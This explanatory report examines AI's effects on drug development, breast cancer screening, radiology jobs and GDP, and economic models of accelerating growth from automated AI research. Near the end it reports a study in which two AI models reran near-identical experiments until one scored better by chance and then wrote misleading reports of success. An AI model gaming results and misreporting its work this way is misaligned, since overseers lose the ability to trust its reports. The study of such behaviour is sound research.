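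In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley argue that the explanation lies mainly in how well laboratory models predict results in patients. Once a good model has produced effective drugs, the industry moves on to other diseases, for which its models are often worse. They reject the usual explanation, that the easiest drugs have already been found, partly because it is often circular. People judge how hard the remaining drugs are to find by how much research each new drug takes.

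Suppose a test in mice gives each molecule a score, and researchers choose the molecule with the highest one. If scores and results in patients both follow a bell curve, then:

expected result in patients = correlation between scores and results × expected top score

| Correlation | Molecules tested | Expected top score (standard deviations above average) | Expected result (standard deviations above average) |
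|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 |

Raising the correlation between molecules' test results and how well they work in people from 0.5 to 0.6 helps slightly more than testing ten times as many molecules. An AI system that proposes molecules faster therefore helps much less than one that predicts which of them will work in people.

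### Targets, molecules and animal tests

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity a drug could change. AI programs search data on genes, proteins and diseases for targets. Chemists then need a molecule that acts on the target without doing much else.

Knowing the target protein's shape helps chemists, and predicting such shapes is AI's most famous contribution to biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure. Working out one structure by experiment could take months or years. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence, often within minutes, and DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Chemists can use a structure to see where a molecule might bind, but not whether blocking the protein will help a patient. X-ray crystallography,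 the older way of finding structures, also improved greatly while Eroom's law held.

The company Insilico Medicine has gone further than most in using AI for both steps. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says its projects have taken 9 to 18 months to produce a molecule ready for development. Conventional methods often take 3 to 6 years to get from a target to phase 1 trials, according to *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026). Zhavoronkov's figure covers only part of that path, but a substantial time saving is plausible.

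The molecule is then tested in cells and animals. These tests often mislead. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, about three-quarters of the cost of developing drugs goes on candidates that look promising at this stage but later prove ineffective, unsafe or unprofitable. The review examines a possible alternative that combines small devices containing living human cells with computer models of the body. If such systems predicted results in patients better than mice do, they could raise the correlation in Scannell and Bosley's argument. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) points out that there is still little evidence that AI's gains in the laboratory carry over into trials.

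### How AI-derived drugs do in trials

A drug that passes animal tests goes through three phases of trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the FDA's approximate rates for drugs advancing from each phase. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts for AI-derived drugs, which come from Jayatunga and colleagues' search of the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI.

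| Phase | Participants | Main purpose | All drugs that move on (%) | AI-derived drugs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Safety and dose | 70 | 21 of 24 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | First evidence that the drug works | 33 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | Benefit and safety on a larger scale | 25–30 | – |

AI-derived drugs did well in phase 1 trials and about as well as other drugs in phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, another 2026 review, offers a convincing interpretation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how long it stays in the body. Phase 2 tests the biological idea that acting on the drug's target will help patients. AI has become good at designing molecules, but it has not yet reduced the risk that the biological idea is wrong.

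The samples are too small to give confidence in either result. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 69 to 96 percent for 21 successes out of 24, and about 17 to 69 percent for 4 out of 10. The first interval only just includes the FDA's 70 percent. The cancer review compares AI-derived drugs with a lower historical rate of 40 to 65 percent, which makes their advantage look larger. It also cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programs work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely to begin with.

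Several prominent AI-derived drug candidates have failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that a drug Verge Genomics identified with AI for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* adds that a drug from Recursion had limited efficacy, and that BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. Most drug candidates fail, so these cases do not show that AI-derived drugs are worse than others.

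By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. An FDA decision is due in early 2027. However, the drug's target was already known, and Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, used physics simulations as well as machine learning. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

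### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a better test case because Insilico used AI to find both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report a phase 2a trial of 71 patients. They randomly assigned 17 patients to placebo and 18 to each of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72 and 83 percent of patients in each drug group had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent on placebo. Serious adverse events were more common at the highest dose than on placebo, with 7 among 18 patients compared with 3 among 17, according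 to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). With so few patients, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The encouraging result was in lung capacity, the amount of air a patient can force out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml at the highest dose (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, with a rough range of −11 to 248 ml calculated from the two intervals, so the trial does not quite rule out that the drug has no effect. The result still justifies a larger trial.

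Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had dosed the first patient in its phase 3 trial. The trial will compare the drug with placebo over 52 weeks in about 320 patients at 47 centers in China. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial starts if all goes well.

*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's more detailed schedule. Insilico expects to enroll the last patient in November 2028, report results in December 2029, apply for approval in March 2030 and receive it that September. Zhavoronkov described the change of pace after discovery as "moving with the speed of traffic". Recruiting patients would take more than half of the four years, treating the last of them one year, and the regulator's review only about six months.

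Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the whole process would take almost 11 years. AJMC reports that the company took 18 months to find the molecule and 30 months to get from the start of its search for a target to the end of the first trials in people. Just reaching those trials often takes 3 to 6 years, so AI may have saved from half a year to more than three years.

### Saving time and raising success rates

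Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4 years for discovery and animal tests and 8 years for trials and approval. AI then cuts the first stage to 1 year. The overall speedup is:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of total time spent in the accelerated stage, and k is how many times faster that stage becomes. With p = 1/3 and k = 4, the speedup is 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/12) = 1.33, and the drug takes 9 years instead of 12. Even if discovery took no time, the speedup would be only 1.5, because 8 years of trials and approval would remain.

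A faster pipeline also doesn't necessarily deliver more drugs per year. Suppose a company puts ten candidates a year into trials and one of them eventually succeeds. If discovery takes three years less, each drug arrives three years earlier, which matters a great deal to patients who are ill now. But once the pipeline adjusts, the company still gets one new drug a year. It could use the time saved to find more candidates, but then it would have to pay for more trials.

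About 10 percent of the drugs that enter phase 1 eventually win approval. If that rose to 20 percent, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each still took 12 years. Each approved drug would also cost less, because there would be four failures for every success instead of nine. If failures now make up 75 percent of the cost and each failure costs the same, the cost per approved drug would fall to 25 + 75 × 4/9 = 58 percent of its old level. That would cut Deloitte's figure of $2.67 billion to about $1.6 billion and reverse about seven years of cost increases at the old pace of Eroom's law.

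So far, AI seems to have improved success rates in phase 1, where there is less to gain than in phase 2. Raising the phase 1 success rate from 70 percent to the 87.5 percent of the AI-derived drugs would produce 25 percent more approvals, if later success rates stayed the same. Raising the phase 2 rate from 33 to 66 percent would double approvals.

AI might also shorten trials, for example by finding eligible patients sooner. Cancer trials would benefit especially, since they last 30 to 40 percent longer than trials in other fields, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026). If AI cut discovery to 1 year and halved the 8 years of trials and approval, a 12-year process would take 5 years.

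### AI in breast cancer screening

Software that reads medical images can reach patients sooner than a drug, because a hospital can add it to its existing equipment and routines. The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each woman's X-ray images. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or screening with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

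*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a woman's screening found nothing and before her next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its aim of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent. It did not show that AI lowers the rate, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases".

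Other results favored AI more clearly. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and produced false positives equally often. It also found 29 percent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

Based on the published percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the 76 extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done any harm, and the trial did not measure deaths.

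The saving in labor is well supported but limited to reading the images. With 44 percent less reading work, each radiologist can cover about 1.8 times as many examinations. If reading made up a fifth of the cost of screening, the pipeline formula would give a gain of 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2/1.8) = 1.10, or about 10 percent for screening as a whole. Staff still have to take the images, examine the women who are called back and treat those who have cancer.

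### The demand for radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active American radiologists has instead grown by about 10 percent. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Hinton has since said he meant only image analysis.

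One reason is that besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Demand has also grown, with caseloads up 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. An aging population and wider insurance coverage contributed, as did AI tools that make scans faster and cheaper to produce, which leads doctors to order more of them.

Payment rules also discourage hospitals from letting AI read scans alone. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital without one would lose that income however accurate its AI was. According to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), the data company MedScout finds that payment also determines which imaging tools spread widely, and that hospitals buy AI to handle more scans,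 not to replace radiologists.

Hinton was therefore wrong about employment, but AI hasn't necessarily failed in radiology. A useful tool would lead to more scans with slightly more radiologists if people wanted many more scans. Spending on radiology can then rise even as one of its tasks becomes much cheaper.

### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic forecast in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects that AI, once powerful enough, will compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10 years. In a passage quoted by Lockwood, he is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year. He therefore accepts that some steps take time no matter how intelligent the researcher is.

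He argues that a few discoveries have driven much of biology's progress, and that the same small group of researchers often made several of them. This suggests that skill matters more than luck, so many skilled AI researchers could make such discoveries much more often. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* calls the forecast "an inspiring vision" and then discusses the obstacles.

Clinical trials are the most obvious bottleneck. If they take 8 years, a drug that AI discovers in year 3 will not reach patients until year 11. Researchers could run ten times as many trials side by side, but that would take far more money and patients. The same number of trials would yield ten times as many drugs if every candidate succeeded instead of one in ten, but AI would have to learn to predict almost perfectly what works in people.

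Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work. More effective drugs do need smaller trials, because the number of patients required is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (size of effect)². If a drug on rentosertib's schedule worked twice as well, it would need a quarter as many patients. Recruitment would then take 6 to 7 months instead of 26, and the time from first patient to approval would fall from 48 months to about 28. But patients would still need a year of treatment, and a small trial is more likely to miss rare side effects. A very effective drug can therefore shorten the process considerably, but not make it ten times as fast.

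The shortage of data may be harder to overcome. The record of phase 2 trials suggests that researchers most lack knowledge of which drug targets matter in people, and much of that knowledge comes from trials. If each trial takes years, researchers can learn from a result and try again only once or twice in a decade. AI could help them get more out of existing records and tissue samples, but they would still have to wait ten years to learn a new drug's ten-year effects, unless AI found an early sign that reliably predicts them.

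Regulation could ease faster than the other constraints, since governments can change it. They approved Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the start of trials. But the official review takes up only six months of the four years in rentosertib's schedule. Regulators could save much more time by accepting smaller or shorter trials, though they would then know less about each drug. Amodei's forecast is therefore more plausible as a claim about discoveries than about people's health within a decade.

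### How much medicine could add to GDP

Suppose the forecast came true for the whole of health care, about 18 percent of American GDP. The formula for the value of infinite productivity, with s = 0.18, gives a one-time gain in GDP of 9 percent if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, and 22 percent if it is 0.5. When productivity rises by a finite factor k, the formula becomes:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = ((1 − s) + s/k^n)^(−1/n), where n = (1 − σ)/σ

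When σ = 0.5, n equals 1 and this becomes the pipeline formula, with health care's share of GDP replacing discovery's share of the time.

| Health-care productivity | GDP gain, σ = 0.3 (%) | GDP gain, σ = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Rises tenfold | 8.8 | 19.3 |
| Becomes infinite | 8.9 | 22.0 |

At σ = 0.3, doubling productivity delivers more than three-quarters of the possible gain. Even the 22 percent gain would add only about 1 percentage point a year to growth if spread over 20 years.

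These figures hold the output of the rest of the economy fixed. If everyone who works in health care moved to equally productive work in other industries, GDP would rise by 33 percent at σ = 0.3 and 49 percent at σ = 0.5. The ceiling also rises if health care makes up a larger share of the economy. At a share of 25 percent, infinite productivity in health care would add 13 percent to GDP at σ = 0.3 and 33 percent at σ = 0.5. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* links the growth of health care's share partly to the Baumol effect.

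Most AI projects affect a much smaller share of GDP. If drugs make up 2 percent of GDP, infinitely productive drug making would add between 0.9 and 2 percent to GDP. Takeda estimates that zasocitinib's annual sales will peak at up to $6 billion, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*. Even if all of those sales were to American patients, they would equal about 0.02 percent of GDP. None of these estimates includes the effect of medical research on growth in other fields.

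### What GDP leaves out

GDP mostly measures the treatment that patients receive, not how healthy they are afterwards. Suppose a hospital treats 100 heart attack patients a year for $20,000 each, and a better technique raises the number of survivors from 80 to 90. If the price index isn't adjusted for survival, the hospital's recorded output stays at $2 million. A cure can even reduce recorded output if a cheap course of pills replaces years of hospital care.

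Drug makers' productivity has the same problem. The American think tank ITIF (2026) calculates from official data that labor productivity in the pharmaceutical industry fell by 2.4 percent a year from 2014 to 2024. This is a poor result for the industry, but the figure reflects the volume of drugs produced, so it is only weak evidence about how fast researchers are finding better treatments.

The largest omission is the value of being alive and well. Economists estimate it from the choices people make about risk. If workers demand an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 higher chance of dying, then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. American government agencies use values of roughly that size when they assess safety rules. If the average worker has 40 years left to live, that comes to $250,000 for each year of life, nearly three times GDP per person.

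About 3 million Americans die each year. If better medicine gave each of them one more healthy year, valued at $250,000, the gain would be worth about $750 billion annually, or 2.5 percent of GDP. GDP would include what patients paid for the treatment and anything they produced by continuing to work. Because most would be retired, GDP would include almost nothing for the extra year itself.

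## How progress in one sector could speed up all the others

Most sectors affect the rest of the economy by selling it a better or cheaper product. A new psoriasis pill helps patients, and may let some of them work more, but it doesn't help anyone discover the next pill. A few products also make research cheaper. DNA sequencers and computers have done this, and AI that designs and runs experiments could do it in every field at once.

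A one-time increase in research capacity is still not enough for a Singularity. Suppose a new tool permanently doubles how much research the world's scientists can do. By Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy (a β of 3.4), TFP would eventually be 2^(1/3.4) = 1.23 times as high as without the tool. Growth would speed up for some decades and then return to its old rate, because the extra discoveries would leave only harder ones to find. Growth can keep accelerating only if the discoveries themselves increase research capacity. AI might create this feedback loop, since better AI software can do more of the research that improves AI software.

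### When software improves itself

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given set of chips. If the number of researchers stays fixed, then in suitable units:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which S increases. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β), which behaves in one of three ways:

- If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find and growth slows as the software improves.
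- If β is 0, growth stays constant.
- If β is below 0, each discovery makes the next one easier. Growth accelerates, and S reaches infinity at a finite date.

In nearly every field that economists have studied, β is above 0, so a fixed team of researchers makes slower and slower progress. But the team need not stay fixed if AI does all the research. Software that gets twice as much work out of the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to S:

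dS/dt = S × S^(1−β) = S^(2−β)

The growth rate is now S^(1−β), so progress can accelerate if β is below 1, where before β had to be below 0. This means progress can accelerate even while ideas are getting harder to find. Economists often use the returns to research, r = 1/β, the percentage gain in a technology from one percent more cumulative research effort. Growth accelerates if r is above 1.

The table shows how long successive doublings of software quality would take if AI did all the research and the first doubling took 12 months.

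| r | Second doubling (months) | Third doubling (months) | Fourth doubling (months) | Time until S becomes infinite (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 48 | 96 | never |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | never |
| 1.2 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 110 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 41 |

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note from the nonprofit Forethought, collects estimates of r from the history of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for training image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For AI software, Forethought favors 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the one before. At 3.6, the equation would reach infinity in about 30 months. Forethought gives even odds that software research alone could sustain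 accelerating progress, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. The wide range makes it hard to justify much more confidence in either direction.

### Better chips and more money

The number of AI researchers depends on chips as well as software. Better chips speed up software research, and better software speeds up chip design, so two feedback loops may accelerate together even if each is too weak to accelerate alone.

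For example, suppose r is 0.6 for both software and chips, and AI does all the research in both. A 1 percent increase in AI labor eventually makes software and chips each 0.6 percent better. AI labor is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises by about 1.2 percent. That increase leads to another of about 1.4 percent, and each later increase is larger than the one before.

Forethought therefore adds the r values of the loops involved. It estimates the chance of accelerating progress at about 75 percent if AI improves both software and chip technology, and at about 90 percent if AI and robots also build the chips.

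Investment creates another feedback loop. If AI raises the economy's output, companies can afford more chips, which can run more AI researchers. Research in fields such as energy, materials and medicine also makes the whole economy more productive, leaving more money to invest.

### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put all these loops into one model of the economy. Growth in their model becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, when approximately:

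1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA + fY > 1

The variables fS, fH, fA and fY are the shares of tasks, from 0 to 1, that AI has automated in software research, chip research, all other research, and the production of goods and services. Each term is the further percentage increase in AI labor that an initial 1 percent increase causes through one of these kinds of work. If the four terms add up to more than 1, each increase in AI labor leads to a larger one.

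The coefficients differ because research pays off at different rates.

- **Software research (1).** One percent more research effort eventually makes software 1 percent better, which is slightly below Forethought's central estimate.
- **Chip research (5).** Bloom and colleagues' β for computer chips is 0.2, and 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Each percent of additional research has bought a very large improvement in chips.
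- **Other research (0.53).** Their β of 3.4 for the whole economy gives an r of only 0.29. But a more productive economy also builds more equipment, so output rises by more than TFP does. To include this effect, we can divide by labor's share of income, which was 58 percent in American private business in 2023. The result is 0.51, close to the coefficient in the model.
- **Production (1).** If AI does a tenth of production tasks, 1 percent more AI labor eventually raises output by about 0.1 percent. At a constant rate of investment, that buys 0.1 percent more chips.

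The condition gives a threshold for each kind of work.

| Where AI automates tasks | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth (%) |
|---|---|
| Software research only | about 100 |
| Chip research only | 20 |
| Other research only | not possible |
| Production only | about 100 |
| All four equally | 13 |

Even full automation of all research outside software and chips would reach only 0.53. The low threshold of 13 percent comes mostly from chips, which supply 5 of the 7.53 points available. The chip coefficient is therefore the most important number to get right, and it is based on decades in which engineers kept finding ways to shrink transistors. Forethought lowers its estimate for chips to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, then lowers it further, without giving a figure, because experts think that current methods are nearing fundamental limits. The threshold for all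 four sectors would be 15 percent with a chip coefficient of 4 and 28 percent with a coefficient of 1.

A threshold of 13 or 20 percent is also demanding because it counts only tasks that AI takes over completely, so that adding AI labor gets more of the work done. If a chip designer works faster with an AI assistant, the task doesn't count as automated. Davidson and colleagues report that their result still holds when human tasks slow down the rest of the work, as long as automation advances fast enough.

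### A singularity within six years

In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has automated all of software research and 5 percent of tasks in the other sectors. They set the model's parameters to match trends in AI progress. Within six years, the simulated economy reaches a singularity, the date at which the equations give infinite output.

The condition explains why so little automation outside software makes such a difference. Software research alone contributes 1.00, which is exactly on the dividing line. Adding 5 percent elsewhere brings the total to 1.33:

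1 × 1.00 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.33

About three-quarters of the extra 0.33 comes from chips. If the software coefficient were 0.5, which Forethought considers reasonable, instead of 1, the total would be 0.83 and growth would not become explosive. With 5 percent automation elsewhere, the software coefficient has to exceed 0.67 for explosive growth. The simulation therefore produces a singularity within several years for some plausible values, but not for others.

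The simulation also assumes complete automation of software research, so its six years are not a forecast counted from 2026. Forethought's estimates are not independent support for the model, because its note is based on then-unpublished mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the four economists who developed the model.

### Medical AI in the condition

Medical research belongs to "other research", the least influential of the four kinds of work. As an illustration, suppose biomedicine makes up a quarter of that research and AI automates all of it. The contribution would be:

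0.53 × 0.25 = 0.13

That is about an eighth of what explosive growth requires. Automating fewer than 3 percent of the tasks in chip research would contribute as much.

The quarter is an assumption, and it is generous to assume complete automation. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do, taken from an American survey of occupations, and classifies only 6 as doable with abstract reasoning alone, such as writing articles and grant applications. The rest include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. If AI automated only those 6 tasks and all 14 mattered equally, the contribution would fall from 0.13 to about 0.06.

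The calculation also assumes that medical research raises output as much as other research does. It probably raises output less, because much of its benefit is longer and healthier lives, which GDP mostly leaves out.

However, the condition omits several indirect routes from medicine to growth. Healthier people can work for more years. Profits from new drugs could pay for more computing power, and methods developed for biology might be useful in AI. Brain research could suggest better designs for AI systems. The first route is the easiest to assess. If better health raised the number of workers by 5 percent, output would eventually rise by roughly 5 percent, but growth would not keep accelerating. Biology methods and brain research could matter much more if they led to a major improvement in AI, though nobody can say in advance whether they will.

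Medicine is more likely to benefit from a feedback loop than to drive one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster than human cognitive work. At such rates, AI could quickly go from doing a negligible part of research to doing most of it. If AI research effort started at 1 percent of the human total and grew 20-fold a year, it would be about four times the human total after two years. But the paper predicts that progress will speed up less in drug development than in mathematics or computational biology, because drug development depends on slow and expensive experiments.

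### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could stay fast long enough to produce a Singularity. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. Anglers catch the easiest fish first, so even a better angler has fewer easy ones left to catch. AI systems doing research would likewise start after people had already solved the easy problems. Even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

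This is true, but the condition for explosive growth already accounts for it, since β is above 0 in all three kinds of research. Progress speeds up only if the number of AI researchers rises faster than research productivity falls. Suppose software becomes 1,000 times better and AI does all the research. If β is 0.5, research productivity falls by a factor of 32, but there are 1,000 times as many researchers, so software improves about 32 times as fast as before. If β is 2, research productivity falls by a factor of a million and progress is 1,000 times slower.

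Thorstad's main example from computing is the falling productivity of chip research, but this example points toward a low β. Research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 18 while the chips improved by a factor of several million, which is why chip research has the largest coefficient in the condition.

He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This is a serious problem for forecasts of a machine thousands of times more intelligent than a person, but less of a problem for the economic loop, which could run on more AI researchers without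 any of them becoming more intelligent. Still, a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may not find what one excellent researcher would, although the two are interchangeable in the equations.

Thorstad is most persuasive on how long accelerating growth can last. By Forethought's figures, world population, for example, took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion. A 1960 model extrapolated this pattern to an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion. Any estimate of r likewise comes from a limited stretch of history and may not hold after another thousandfold improvement.

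Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall below 1, so it and Thorstad disagree about how much progress happens before then. Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but says that some weaker economic claims, though contentious, "merit serious consideration". His argument would be compatible with growth that accelerated for a decade and then levelled off, which could still transform the economy.

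### Automating all work, not just research

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, thinks such forecasts put too much weight on research. It expects AI to speed up growth mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy.

Its first argument is that formal research has contributed only a modest part of past growth. American labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to privately funded research. Epoch AI adds a similar amount for publicly funded research, bringing the total to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from more capital per hour worked, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

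Epoch AI also compares the effects of doubling labor and doubling research. Doubling all labor would raise output by about 52 percent, since each additional percent of labor raises output by 0.6 percent. An additional percent of research effort raises output by about a fifth as much, so doubling research effort would raise output by about 9 percent. Even if research were responsible for all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the gain would be about 23 percent.

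These figures support Epoch AI's view if AI can do almost any job and there is plenty of it. They support it less while AI labor is scarce. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so doubling research effort takes about a twentieth as many AI workers as doubling labor in general. Per dollar of wages replaced, an AI worker in research would eventually raise output about four times as much as one elsewhere. But the company that pays for research often captures only part of this benefit, as Epoch AI points out, so it may use AI for ordinary work anyway.

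The condition for explosive growth partly supports Epoch AI's view, because automating a tenth of production adds 0.10 toward meeting it, while automating a tenth of research outside software and chips adds only 0.05. The main disagreement is about software and chips. Epoch AI argues that software research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a shortage of computing power would soon stop a feedback loop based on software alone. This is a good objection to a threshold that counts only software, but a weaker one to a model in which chips and investment also grow.

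Epoch AI also expects AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research, because researchers need so many different skills. If that is right, a long period of visible disruption in the labor market would come before any research-driven acceleration. So far, AI companies have handed their own work to AI faster than most other businesses have, but this is compatible with the prediction, which is about fully automating research.

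Epoch AI does not expect growth to stay slow. It thinks broad automation could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as today. On either view, one excellent medical application would not be enough to speed up the whole economy.

### How far AI has automated AI research

Nobody has a good measurement of fS, the automated share of software research. Epoch AI has proposed a detailed list of the tasks in an AI researcher's job, which would make it possible to track the share over time.

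Usage figures for AI agents don't measure how much research the agents have automated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human work. Agents therefore supply about three-quarters of the combined working time, up from less than half in June 2026. But they may spend many of those hours on experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run, while people still choose the projects and check the results.

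A more direct test is to ask AI to complete a research project alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. They asked each model to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. For comparison, they used a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. In that method, an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes.

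Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of that gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye credit it with 15 percent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and then wrote misleading reports of their success. People would therefore have to check all their work, which would reduce the time automation saves.

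Two newer models probably had the published method in their training data but still did not fully match it, so having ideas is not the only difficulty. However, the test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

AI does much better when people choose the problem and another program writes the code. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended research tasks. Each AI model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. At least two human experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

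The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing power for their experiments as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much to run as the average human attempt. Computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can do, so using it twice as efficiently is valuable even if people still do the rest of the job.

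The trend in these results is less clear. Measured by computing power saved, the best models' performance has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by final scores, performance kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The two measures can differ because a slightly better score may require many more experiments, so a small gain in the score can count as a large saving in computing power. The faster trend is therefore weak evidence that AI's research ability has begun to improve faster.

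If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, new models should also be improving faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the results for METR, an organization that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

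The acceleration may have a cause other than AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the improvement should slow once that backlog is gone, whereas it should continue or speed up if AI is doing more and more of the research.

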